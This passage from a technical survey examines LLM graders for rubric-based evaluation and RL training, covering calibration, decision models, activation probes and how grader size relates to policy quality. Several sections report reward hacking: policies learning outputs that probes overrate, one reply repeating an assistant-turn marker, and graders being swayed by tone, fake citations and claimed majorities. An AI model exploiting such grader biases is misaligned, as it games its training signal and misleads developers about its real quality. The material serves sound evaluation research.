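|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the full record | – | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, final response only | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the full record | – | 84% | 13% |

About 30% of the human-labelled criteria were unmet, so a grader that rejected everything would have an F1 of 0.46. Reading only the final response does better than that, but far worse than inspecting the files. It was useless for detecting the planted faults, since Autorubric raised more alarms on clean runs than on faulty ones.

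Most of Sauron's advantage seems to come from having the record of the agent's actions. Removing it lowered F1 by 0.15 on a smaller test set, while removing the separate check of claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. The test set included some of the planted faults, many of which show up only in the record, so the 0.15 drop is probably larger than it would be on ordinary tasks.

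Extra tools help less when the criterion already contains the answer. Dücker and colleagues tested Gandalf with and without access to market data and company filings, and with and without written guidance on banking conventions. Its F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in all four combinations. They suggest this is because the files already held much of the same data and many criteria state the expected value. The type of check made a larger difference. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that required it to confirm a stated figure, 7.0% of those that required it to recalculate one, and 15.4% of those that required it to trace a value from one file to another.

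Neither group trained a policy with its grader, so the effect of these more accurate verdicts on training is unknown.

### When the reference answer is too narrow

Stating the expected value in a criterion makes the verdict easy to check, but a correct answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee can then fail. Doctors often start frail older patients on 2.5 mg of amlodipine. If the user asks on behalf of such a patient, an answer recommending that dose fails "states the starting dose as 5 mg a day" but would pass "states the correct starting dose", provided the grader knew that 2.5 mg was appropriate.

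*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions with official answers, shows that a grader's errors can be very one-sided. Its grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people judged correct but accepted only about 3% of those they judged wrong. Many of the wrongly rejected answers may have resembled the study's example, which was consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer. A stricter human reader might also have rejected some of these.

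*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for short factual answers. Graders that rely only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits, while graders without one tend to accept too many wrong answers. The problem is smaller when a question has one short answer. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5 mini was given the official answers and agreed with a human, who was not a clinician, on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers about medical images.

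Several changes can make a reference less rigid:

- **A tolerance.** "Within ±5% of $102.1bn" accepts anything from about $97.0bn to $107.2bn. A margin of that kind suits a market value but not an exact count.
- **A list of acceptable answers.** *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave its grader such a list for questions with several right answers, and the grader agreed with a human on 99.3% of verdicts.
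- **A stated condition.** "Gives 5 mg a day, or 2.5 mg for a frail older patient" accepts both doses without accepting 2.5 mg for everyone.
- **A separate path for alternatives.** *SoK* (2026), on the grading of legal answers, recommends separate scoring for valid arguments that the model solution didn't include. It would also judge later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that one mistake isn't punished repeatedly.

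Each of these requires the author to think of the alternatives in advance, and even careful authors miss some. One example of a good criterion in the rubric-writing guide by Tkachenko and colleagues requires the response to place Tokyo's Imperial Palace at 139.75° E and 35.69° N. The palace grounds are roughly 1.1 kilometres long from north to south, which is about 0.01 degrees of latitude. A response that gave 35.68° N could also be right, but a literal grader would reject it.

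Evidence checks don't remove this problem. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and in 48 of these it applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. In 34 of them, it rejected a response over the literal wording or a single clause, although the annotators considered the criterion satisfied overall. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

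Graders don't always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to judge by the new reference. Their accuracy fell sharply because they relied on what they had learned in training, and common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. This could occasionally lead a grader to accept a correct answer when the rubric is wrong. But a grader may also ignore a reference value that is newer than its training data, such as a revised dose, even though the reference matters most in such cases.

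## Turning verdicts into calibrated probabilities

A verdict of "met" doesn't show whether the grader was sure or nearly chose "unmet". A probability does, and developers can get one in four ways:

- They can read the token probability. Just before a grader writes "yes" or "no", the model assigns a probability to each word. If "yes" has 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, the probability that the criterion is met is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.
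- They can ask the grader to state a number, such as 80%.
- They can repeat the question and take the share of "yes" answers, so six out of eight gives 0.75.
- They can train a small classifier on labelled examples. Its input may be the grader's answers or the internal activations of a small model such as Qwen3 1.7B.

The share of "yes" answers across repeated runs gives little information about how likely a verdict is to be right if the grader nearly always gives the same answer, as GPT-5 mini did on ProfBench. The share is then close to 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong.

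### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error compares the average probability in each bin with the share of criteria that are met. The Brier score measures how far each probability is from the right answer:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability of "met", and y is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if it isn't. A perfect grader scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. In the following example, three graders judge the same five criteria.

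| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for each of the four met criteria | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability for the one unmet criterion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Grader A's probability of 0.8 matches the share of criteria that are met, so its calibration error is 0. However, its probabilities don't distinguish the unmet criterion from the others. Grader B separates them perfectly, but its probabilities are slightly too far from 0 and 1, so its calibration error is 4/5 × 0.1 + 1/5 × 0.1 = 0.10. Grader C has the same calibration error as B but a much worse Brier score, (4 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.17, because it is confidently wrong about the last criterion.

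### Decision models

A decision model receives a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two of them in autumn 2026, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which is built on the open language model Qwen3.8 27B. They compared both with three inexpensive conventional graders, which write a verdict and an explanation. The test used 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks, divided into nine sets. Two of the sets, RiceChem and HealthBench, contain only yes-or-no criteria.

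| Grader | Accuracy, RiceChem | Accuracy, HealthBench | Calibration error, RiceChem | Calibration error, HealthBench | Cost of all nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% | 0.096 | 0.073 | $0.06 |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% | 0.087 | 0.139 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% | – | – | $1.84 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% | – | – | $4.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% | – | – | $20.59 |

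The decision models are about as accurate as the ordinary graders and far cheaper. Across all nine sets, Jev was significantly better in 4 of 27 comparisons with an ordinary grader and significantly worse in 4, while the Decider was better in 8 and worse in 5. Jev finished in 29 seconds, compared with 14 minutes for the fastest ordinary grader. The ordinary graders cost more partly because they were asked about one criterion at a time, but even with whole rubrics in one call they cost 16 to 182 times as much as Jev.

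The HealthBench accuracies are low for such clear cases. The sample excludes cases where the physicians tied, and in 356 of the 406 cases two physicians gave the same answer, so disagreement among physicians can't explain most of the errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch didn't collect probabilities from the ordinary graders, so their study can't show which kind of grader is better calibrated. But it does show that a grader can have low calibration error and still give poor verdicts. When Jev received each RiceChem criterion as a bare yes-or-no question, it accepted 61% of the unmet criteria. Adding definitions of "met" and "unmet" reduced this to 35%, but calibration error fell much less, from 0.077 to 0.056. The same definitions lowered the Decider's accuracy on HealthBench by 7.6 points, so the wording of the question matters for decision models too.

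Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how well eight decision models, including these two, and seven ordinary graders chose the better of two responses. The results therefore bear only indirectly on single criteria. On a varied set of user questions, the decision models were right 65% to 78% of the time, and the five graders from 2026 were right 72% to 80%. The typical 2026 grader cost 37 times as much as the typical decision model.

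Calibration varied widely, even for the same model. Clef had a calibration error of 0.02 on pairs of answers to maths and science questions but 0.18 on the varied questions. On the varied questions, Solar Decide was 90% sure on average but right only 67% of the time. Kev 4B was right on 99% of the maths and science pairs but had a calibration error of 0.20, so it must have been far too cautious.

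Good calibration didn't protect a model from irrelevant cues. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better maths and science answers with versions rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. All eight models were biased in this test, including the well-calibrated Clef. Some of the fall may be justified, since the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear.

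### Why both kinds of grader are "wrong in the same places"

Decision models write no reasoning, but where they were most confidently wrong, ordinary graders usually gave the same wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on the seven sets in which most criteria have graded levels, such as "dull", "somewhat interesting" and "interesting". They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set and compared them with the three ordinary graders' answers. Of those graders' 252 answers, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50.3% would have matched, based on how often each grader gave that wrong answer to other responses with the same criterion and label. For the Decider's confident errors, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 47.9%.

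The overlap was smaller on yes-or-no criteria, at least for the Decider. On HealthBench, the ordinary graders repeated its confident errors 44.4% of the time, compared with an expected 24.8%.

Some of the shared errors may come from the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. In one set of chat replies, one criterion was that the reply make good use of a supplied fact. For 18 replies the data contained no fact, yet the majority of human raters marked the criterion as met every time. Jev marked it as unmet for 16 of them, which is a reasonable reading of the criterion.

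In other cases the human raters probably had information that the graders lacked. On essays by people learning English, Jev, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the human grade only 13% to 15% of the time, and almost all of Jev's wrong grades were too harsh. The raters had trained on essays of this kind, so they knew roughly how many errors are normal for a learner. The graders had only descriptions such as "some errors in grammar and usage". However, the Decider matched 47% of the human grades with the same descriptions, and nobody has explained why.

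Lukassen and colleagues also found that cues tended to change both kinds of grader's verdicts on the same prompts. Whether a cue changed a verdict depended heavily on the prompt, and these effects correlated at 0.95 between decision models and the 2026 graders. Common origins could explain some of this, since five of the eight decision models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen language models. But turning a language model into a decision model can also add a bias. A claim that most people prefer the worse answer changed 6% of verdicts beyond chance for Qwen3.8 27B, but 26% for the Decider and 27% for Clef, which are both built on it.

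### Stated and token probabilities

For an ordinary grader, asking for a probability may work better than reading token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of responses. One prompt asked for the probability that response A was better than B. The other asked only for "A" or "B", and Landesberg read the token probabilities. The table groups the pairs by the probability given to A.

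| Range | Stated probability, average | Share where A was better | Token probability, average | Share where A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean error over the five groups, counting each group equally regardless of size, was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities fell in the two outer groups, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by size would probably raise their mean error. Landesberg's explanation is that the token probability measures how firmly the model has settled on a word, while asking for a number makes it consider the uncertainty. The stated probabilities were still far from perfect, since response A was better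 less often at a stated probability of about 0.69 than at about 0.43.

This result may not carry over to single criteria. Many pairs are so closely matched that a probability near 0.5 is right, while a criterion such as whether a response tells the user to call emergency services is usually clearly met or clearly unmet. The share of criteria that are met also varies between datasets, which affects calibration. The decision models can also give fairly well calibrated probabilities without written deliberation, at least after suitable training. A direct test would collect both kinds of probability from the same grader on criteria with expert labels. RiceChem, with 8,392 labelled response-criterion pairs, would be large enough.

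### Fitting probabilities to human raters

Any of these probabilities can be corrected if human ratings are available. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of calibrated rubric scoring in *LLM-RUBRIC*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo nine questions about conversations with a technical support assistant, including whether the assistant was concise, whether it cited good sources, and how satisfied the user would be overall. Most answers were on a scale from 1 to 4, and they fed the token probability of every possible answer into a small neural network.

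The network predicts how a particular person would answer. Each of its layers has weights that all raters share, plus an adjustment for the individual:

weights for rater a = shared weights + adjustment for a

The network outputs a probability for each rating a particular person could give. Its prediction for one question uses the grader's answers to all nine, so an unfavorable answer about citations can lower the predicted satisfaction. Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 sets of ratings by 24 people, first on all nine questions and then on satisfaction alone. They tested it on 223 new conversations that real users had with the assistant and rated themselves.

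| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's own probabilities | 0.90 |
| The same average rating every time | 0.82 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.78 |
| Network using all nine questions, no individual adjustments | 0.60 |
| Full network | 0.42 |

Before calibration, the grader did worse than a constant guess. Most of the improvement came from adding the other questions and the individual adjustments. On synthetic conversations, the full network's calibration error was below 0.05 for each of the four ratings.

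On the synthetic conversations, the network's error was 0.40 and its correlation with the human ratings was also 0.40, which seem inconsistent. If a constant guess has an error of 0.82, a predictor with that correlation can't have an error below about 0.75 on the same ratings. The two figures may cover different groupings of the ratings, so the size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table.

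Decision models don't need ratings from each new user, but they can't learn how those users apply a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a layer like the one in LLM-Rubric would correct for a constant difference between graders and human raters. On the learner essays, raising every grade by one level increased GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 14% to 47% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 30% to 60%. Human raters matched one another 51% of the time. The researchers chose the shift using the same essays, so these gains are somewhat optimistic.

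For a yes-or-no criterion, the closest equivalent is to move the threshold for "met". This helps only if the grader is consistently too strict or too lenient. In one version of the RiceChem test, the best threshold for Jev on training data was 0.58, but using it lowered accuracy on new answers from 80.1% to 78.9%.

### Deferring uncertain verdicts

A calibrated probability gives the expected error rate of each verdict. If P(met) is 0.9, "met" should be wrong 10% of the time, so a developer can accept verdicts when the probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1 and send the rest to a person. Jev's probabilities on RiceChem fit this use, since its error rate was below 10% when the probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and 46% when it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

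Sending uncertain verdicts to another model mostly saves money. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev answered first and an ordinary grader decided the uncertain cases. When they chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the largest gain over the best single grader was 1.5 points, on HealthBench. A version that matched Gemini 3.8 Flash on HealthBench cost 16% as much. Such a system can beat the second grader only on cases where Jev is confident and right and the second grader is wrong, and these are rare when the two share errors. An expert should be a better fallback than another model, but would never see the cases where Jev is confident and wrong.

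The cost of an error matters as well as its probability. A wrong verdict changes a rubric's total in proportion to the criterion's weight, so the expected change is |weight| × min(p, 1 − p). Suppose a grader gives these probabilities for a response to the peanut message:

| Criterion | Weight | P(met) | Expected change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services | 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Use an injector | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
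| Give an antihistamine tablet | −4 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

Landesberg studied a grader that chose the best of four responses. When the gaps between the scores were larger, the grader made slightly fewer errors, but the errors it did make were slightly worse. The size of the gap was therefore almost useless for deciding when to ask for a better label.

### Probabilities as rewards

Training can also use the probabilities directly by multiplying each weight by P(met). For the response in the table, this soft reward is (5 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.10 − 4 × 0.60) / 8 = 0.33. With ordinary verdicts and a threshold of 0.5, the reward is (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. If the probability for the tablet falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the ordinary reward rises to 0.625, but the soft reward rises only to 0.41. Soft rewards therefore change less when a probability crosses the threshold by a small amount, and they are right on average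 if the probabilities are calibrated.

Soft rewards also expose a policy in training to small biases that a verdict would hide. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, covering tone, fake citations, claimed majorities and the order of the answers, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. A policy gains nothing from such a shift when the reward uses verdicts, but with soft rewards it could learn to produce the tone or citations that raise the probability. Neither decision-model study trained a policy, so the size of this risk is unknown.

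Recalibration won't reliably remove such a bias. Landesberg shows that any correction that preserves the order of the scores also leaves the choice of the best response unchanged. On a single criterion, a response that gained from its tone would therefore still rank too high. With several criteria, recalibration can change the order of the totals, but the new order isn't necessarily better.

### Errors concentrated in one kind of criterion

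Calibration error is an average, so it can be zero even when a grader is poorly calibrated on one kind of criterion. Suppose a grader gives each of 100 criteria a 0.9 probability of being met. All 75 criteria about facts are met, but only 15 of the 25 about tone are. In total 90 are met, so the calibration error is 0. But the grader is wrong on 40% of the tone criteria, and a rule that accepts every verdict at 0.9 would accept all ten errors.

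Jev's confidence failed in a similar way on a set of chat replies. The table includes only verdicts in the top quarter of Jev's confidence scale.

| Criterion | Confident verdicts | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply is engaging | 27 | 22 | 81% |
| All other criteria | 106 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 133 | 25 | 19% |

Across the whole set, more confident verdicts were wrong less often, but on "engaging" the error rate was above 80% at every level of confidence. The human raters gave most of these replies the top grade, perhaps because they were comparing them with other replies in the same collection. Sending every verdict on "engaging" to a person would have avoided 22 of the 25 confident errors, although Rao and Callison-Burch singled out this criterion only after seeing the results.

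Finding such a criterion in advance requires separate gold labels for each kind of criterion. About a dozen labelled verdicts would usually reveal a gap as large as the one in the tone example, where the grader gives 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6. If the true probability were 0.8, detecting the gap would take about 85.

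## Training with small and large graders

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than a benchmark. A modest run with 8 prompts per step, 4 responses per prompt and 7.5 criteria per response takes 240 verdicts per step, or 192,000 over 800 steps. A small grader would need much less compute to produce them. Small models judged single criteria much less accurately than the best graders on RubricEval and RuVerBench, but those results don't show whether training with small graders produces worse policies.

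Because GRPO compares rewards only within a group, a more accurate grader isn't always more useful. Suppose four responses deserve 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A grader that adds 0.2 to each score has an average error of 0.2, yet every advantage is right. A grader that gives all four 0.5 has an average error of only 0.05, but the policy learns nothing from it. As the policy changes during training, it may also start to write responses that the grader overrates, and a set of responses collected beforehand contains few of those.

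### Reading verdicts from a model's activations

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting verdicts from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters: written verdicts, yes/no token probabilities, and a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input).

For the probe, the model reads the question, the response and one criterion. The researchers record the activations of one layer at the last token, as a list of numbers h, and convert them into a probability:

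P(met) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the language model. GPT-4o supplied the labels for training and testing. The test covered 300 questions from RaR-Science, the science dataset released with *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each question had a reference answer and an answer by Qwen3-4B, for 4,518 verdicts in all. The table shows macro F1 against GPT-4o's labels.

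| Model size | Written verdict | Yes/no token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Even the smallest probe did better than the 8B model's written verdicts. The 1.7B model's written verdicts erred mostly by accepting unmet criteria. Its error counts imply that it accepted about 90% of them, compared with about 18% for the probe. In one example, an answer said only that stars convert hydrogen into helium by nuclear fusion. The criterion also required an explanation of how fusion turns mass into energy, but the written verdict was "met".

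Xie and colleagues conclude that small models encode useful information about a criterion that their written verdicts don't reliably express. That is plausible, but some of the probe's advantage comes from having learned GPT-4o's threshold for counting a criterion as met. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model to write verdicts, using GPT-4o's labels, raised its macro F1 from 0.443 to 0.708, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the probe. Fine-tuning might have helped more if the examples had matched the test, since they contained whole rubrics and the test asked about one criterion at a time. On a second dataset, where every rubric has six criteria in a fixed format, the fine-tuned 1.7B model's written verdicts beat its probe (0.902 against 0.875 in weighted accuracy).

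A probe needs few labels. Cutting the training questions from 1,000 to 100 lowered macro F1 only from 0.834 to 0.805. Unfamiliar responses are a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families, Mistral and OLMo, to the test questions, which doubled the number of verdicts. The 1.7B probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 84% to 75% on the enlarged set, so it must have been about 65% on the new answers alone. The probe still did much better than the other two methods, but a policy's responses also move away from those the probe was fitted on as training proceeds.

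### Which grader trained the best policy

Xie and colleagues then trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five graders, keeping everything else the same, including the prompts, rubrics and GRPO settings. GPT-4o scored each trained policy on 100 reserved questions. The last column repeats the macro F1 for that size and type of grader. That score is only a guide, because they fitted the main training probe separately, on 500 labelled responses.

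| Grader in training | Policy score | 95% interval | Macro F1 on fixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 | – |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 | 0.835 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 | 0.851 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 | 0.864 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 | 0.609 |

The 1.7B probe produced the highest-scoring policy. Its grading took 2.3 hours, while the 8B model's written verdicts took 25.0 hours, 10.7 times as long. Using the probe shortened the whole run only from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because grading calls run in parallel and much of the remaining time goes to the policy's own computation. GPT-4o's labels for the probe cost about $2.43.

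The 1.7B probe is clearly more efficient than written verdicts, but its lead in quality is uncertain. Their intervals overlap widely and reflect only the choice of test questions. They leave out variation between training runs, because each grader trained one policy from one random seed. The 1.7B probe is also the best of four probes. If the differences among the four are mostly chance, their average is a fairer figure, and that average (0.575) is slightly below the score for written verdicts.

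### GPT-4o as teacher and examiner

GPT-4o supplied the probes' training labels and also computed the final scores. If GPT-4o tends to accept a certain kind of incomplete explanation, a probe can learn the same tendency, and a policy trained with that probe can learn to write such explanations and score higher. The 8B model that wrote its own verdicts had no access to GPT-4o's labels. This favours the probes by an unknown amount, and their lead of 0.049 is small enough for this to matter.

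Xie and colleagues ran several checks, but none compares these two policies. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe 72 times and the untrained one 6 times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, the trained policy scored 38.8%, up from 33.5% before training. Both results suggest that training with the probe really improved the policy. GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 85% of criteria, but those labels were for fixed responses, not ones the trained policies wrote.

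The missing test would be easy to run. Researchers could also test the policy trained on written verdicts on GPQA-Diamond, and have people compare its answers with those of the policy trained with the probe, without telling them which policy wrote each answer.

### Why the most accurate probe gave the worst policy

Among the probes, the 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses but trained the lowest-scoring policy. To find out why, Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four responses from step 800, when they compared the policies.

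| Grader in training | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe gave almost every response full marks, which left GRPO with almost no differences in score to learn from. Some versions of GRPO divide by the group's standard deviation. When that is only 0.0005, dividing by it makes tiny differences count as much as meaningful ones, so the policy may learn from noise.

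The 8B probe's average reward was 0.49 higher than GPT-4o's final score for the policy it trained. The gap was 0.27 for the 1.7B probe and only 0.11 for written verdicts. These gaps are rough, because the rewards come from a few training prompts and the scores from the reserved ones, but they fit the idea that the policies had learned to write responses that the probes overrate. One response from the 8B probe's policy repeated the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it zero.

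We can't conclude that larger probes are generally worse rewards from one run per size and eight groups per grader. We also don't know whether the written verdicts kept more variation because the model wrote them or because they are yes-or-no decisions. The probes gave probabilities as rewards, which can change with small shifts in style that leave a verdict unchanged. Training with those probabilities converted to "met" or "unmet" would separate the two explanations.

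### How good criteria can replace a large grader

*Rubrics as Rewards* made an early case that a rubric matters more than the size of the grader. Its experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with four different graders. Each grader gave a single rating from 1 to 10, either with the rubric in view or without it. These are the trained policies' scores:

| Grader in training | With rubric | Without rubric | Difference |
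|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | +2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | +0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | +4.7 |

Without a rubric, the 7B grader trained clearly the worst policy. With one, its policy scored higher than those of the 14B and 32B graders. According to *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics help small graders by breaking the evaluation into simpler checks. The 7B result supports this, but the 14B grader gained almost nothing from the rubric, so the benefit isn't as consistent as the paper claims. GPT-4o mini scored the policies in the paper's main evaluation, and if it did so here too, its lead may partly reflect bias towards the policy it had trained. The experiment also doesn't show how well small graders judge each criterion separately, because these graders rated each response as a whole and could weigh the criteria in any way.

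In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain more specifically what makes a rubric easy to apply. They prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed for a verdict, as the amlodipine criterion does by stating the dose. For example, they prefer "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" to "Provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands".

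Open-ended questions make such criteria hard to write, so QUBRIC rewrites the questions as well. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite asked for the upper limit in a society's 2018 guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six of the resulting criteria, so even a perfect grader would have given them the same reward. QUBRIC's rewrite described an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL and asked for a medical consultant's judgment. Ten of its 13 criteria distinguished between the responses, including one that required ruling out natural causes. QUBRIC also keeps only questions that the untrained policy passes 20% to 50% of the time. Removing that filter lowered the trained policy's score on difficult prompts from 76.5 to 69.7.

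Zhang and colleagues report that, with rubrics built in this way, replacing their main training grader, Qwen3-235B, with a 32B model left the policy's quality "essentially unchanged". This is good evidence that training doesn't always need a very large grader. But the 32B grader was still as large as the policy, so the result is little evidence of how well a grader with one or two billion parameters would work.

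They also compared five large graders with human labels on 100 verdicts.

| Grader | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

The annotators saw the graders' labels and reasons, which may have raised agreement. Still, nearly all of Qwen3-235B's errors were false positives, and the policy trained with it improved on legal and moral reasoning tests scored by Claude Sonnet 4, a much stricter grader. Lenient grading in training therefore didn't prevent gains under strict grading. Because the two graders come from different model families, the gains are also less likely to result from grading tendencies they share.

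There is weaker direct evidence that QUBRIC's preferred kind of criterion is easier to grade. Four of these graders agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 at an average kappa of 0.72 on criteria that contain the needed knowledge and 0.61 on criteria that don't. But only 59 of the 5,386 criteria lacked that knowledge, so the second kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2.

### EvoLM's rubrics adapt to the grader

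In *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), training with a 1.7B grader produced a better policy than training with graders up to eight times its size. Qwen3-8B both answers prompts and writes rubrics. Training alternates between these two tasks every 50 steps, while the grader stays frozen.

To train the rubric writer, EvoLM shows the grader a pair of responses and rewards rubrics that widen the gap between their scores:

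rubric reward = 0.7 × (score of preferred response − score of other response) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric's format is valid, otherwise 0)

The method chooses the preferred response automatically. In the main set-up, the preferred response is the policy's current one, and the other comes from an earlier stage of training. The method assumes that the policy has improved in between.

Li and colleagues repeated the training with graders of five sizes. They scored the trained policies on 12 benchmarks. A program can check the answers on most of them, so the results depend much less on a model's opinion than in Xie and colleagues' experiment. They also tested each grader and its rubrics on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best response from a fixed set.

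| Grader size | Accuracy on fixed responses | Trained policy, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4B | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8B | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14B | 67.6% | 69.0% |

Accuracy on fixed responses triples from the smallest grader to the largest, but the policies trained with them score within three points of one another. Across the five rows, the correlation between grader accuracy and policy score is −0.12. The mismatch is greater for a conventional reward model, which scores responses without a rubric. It reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2, well above every grader in the table, but the policy trained with it was the weakest in the study's main comparison (59.7%).

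The lack of a trend across the five graders matters more than their ranking. Changing how often EvoLM alternated between its two tasks, or which pairs it used, moved the policy's score by one to two points, so the 0.3-point lead of the 1.7B grader over the 14B one could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't include the policy's score before training, so one can't tell how much of the 67.9% under the 0.6B grader came from training.

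Another difficulty is that the rubrics changed along with the grader, because each grader size had its own rubric writer, which learned to write criteria that grader could use. One prompt asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the rubric had five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the response "correctly uses a method to find the maximum area". After training with the 1.7B grader, 80% of the weight was on a single criterion, that the answer is 144. The grader no longer had to work through the mathematics, because the 8B rubric writer had already solved the problem. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria that contain a specific value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share that were little more than a label, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%.

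EvoLM therefore compares five pairs of rubric writer and grader, rather than five graders alone. A 4B grader may have received vaguer rubrics because it could already tell the responses apart without precise ones. The result shows that a small grader can be enough when a larger model writes rubrics to suit it, but not that an existing rubric would work as well with a smaller grader. When Li and colleagues kept the trained rubrics fixed and replaced the 1.7B grader with an 8B one, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 46.0% to 62.4%. They didn't train a policy with that combination, which would have been the more informative test.

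Adapting the rubric can also introduce errors. The rubric writer isn't given the official answer, so if it had calculated 140 instead of 144, the grader would have marked 140 as correct. A larger grader might notice such an error, but a small one that only looks for the number won't.

### When a larger grader is worth its cost

*RubricRL* (2025), which trains image generators with rubrics, provides a counterexample. A 32B grader led to a better policy than 7B and 3B graders, and a stronger proprietary grader beat all three. This doesn't have to conflict with the results for text. A criterion can specify three red cups on the left of the table, but however clearly it is worded, the grader still has to count the cups and locate them in the image.

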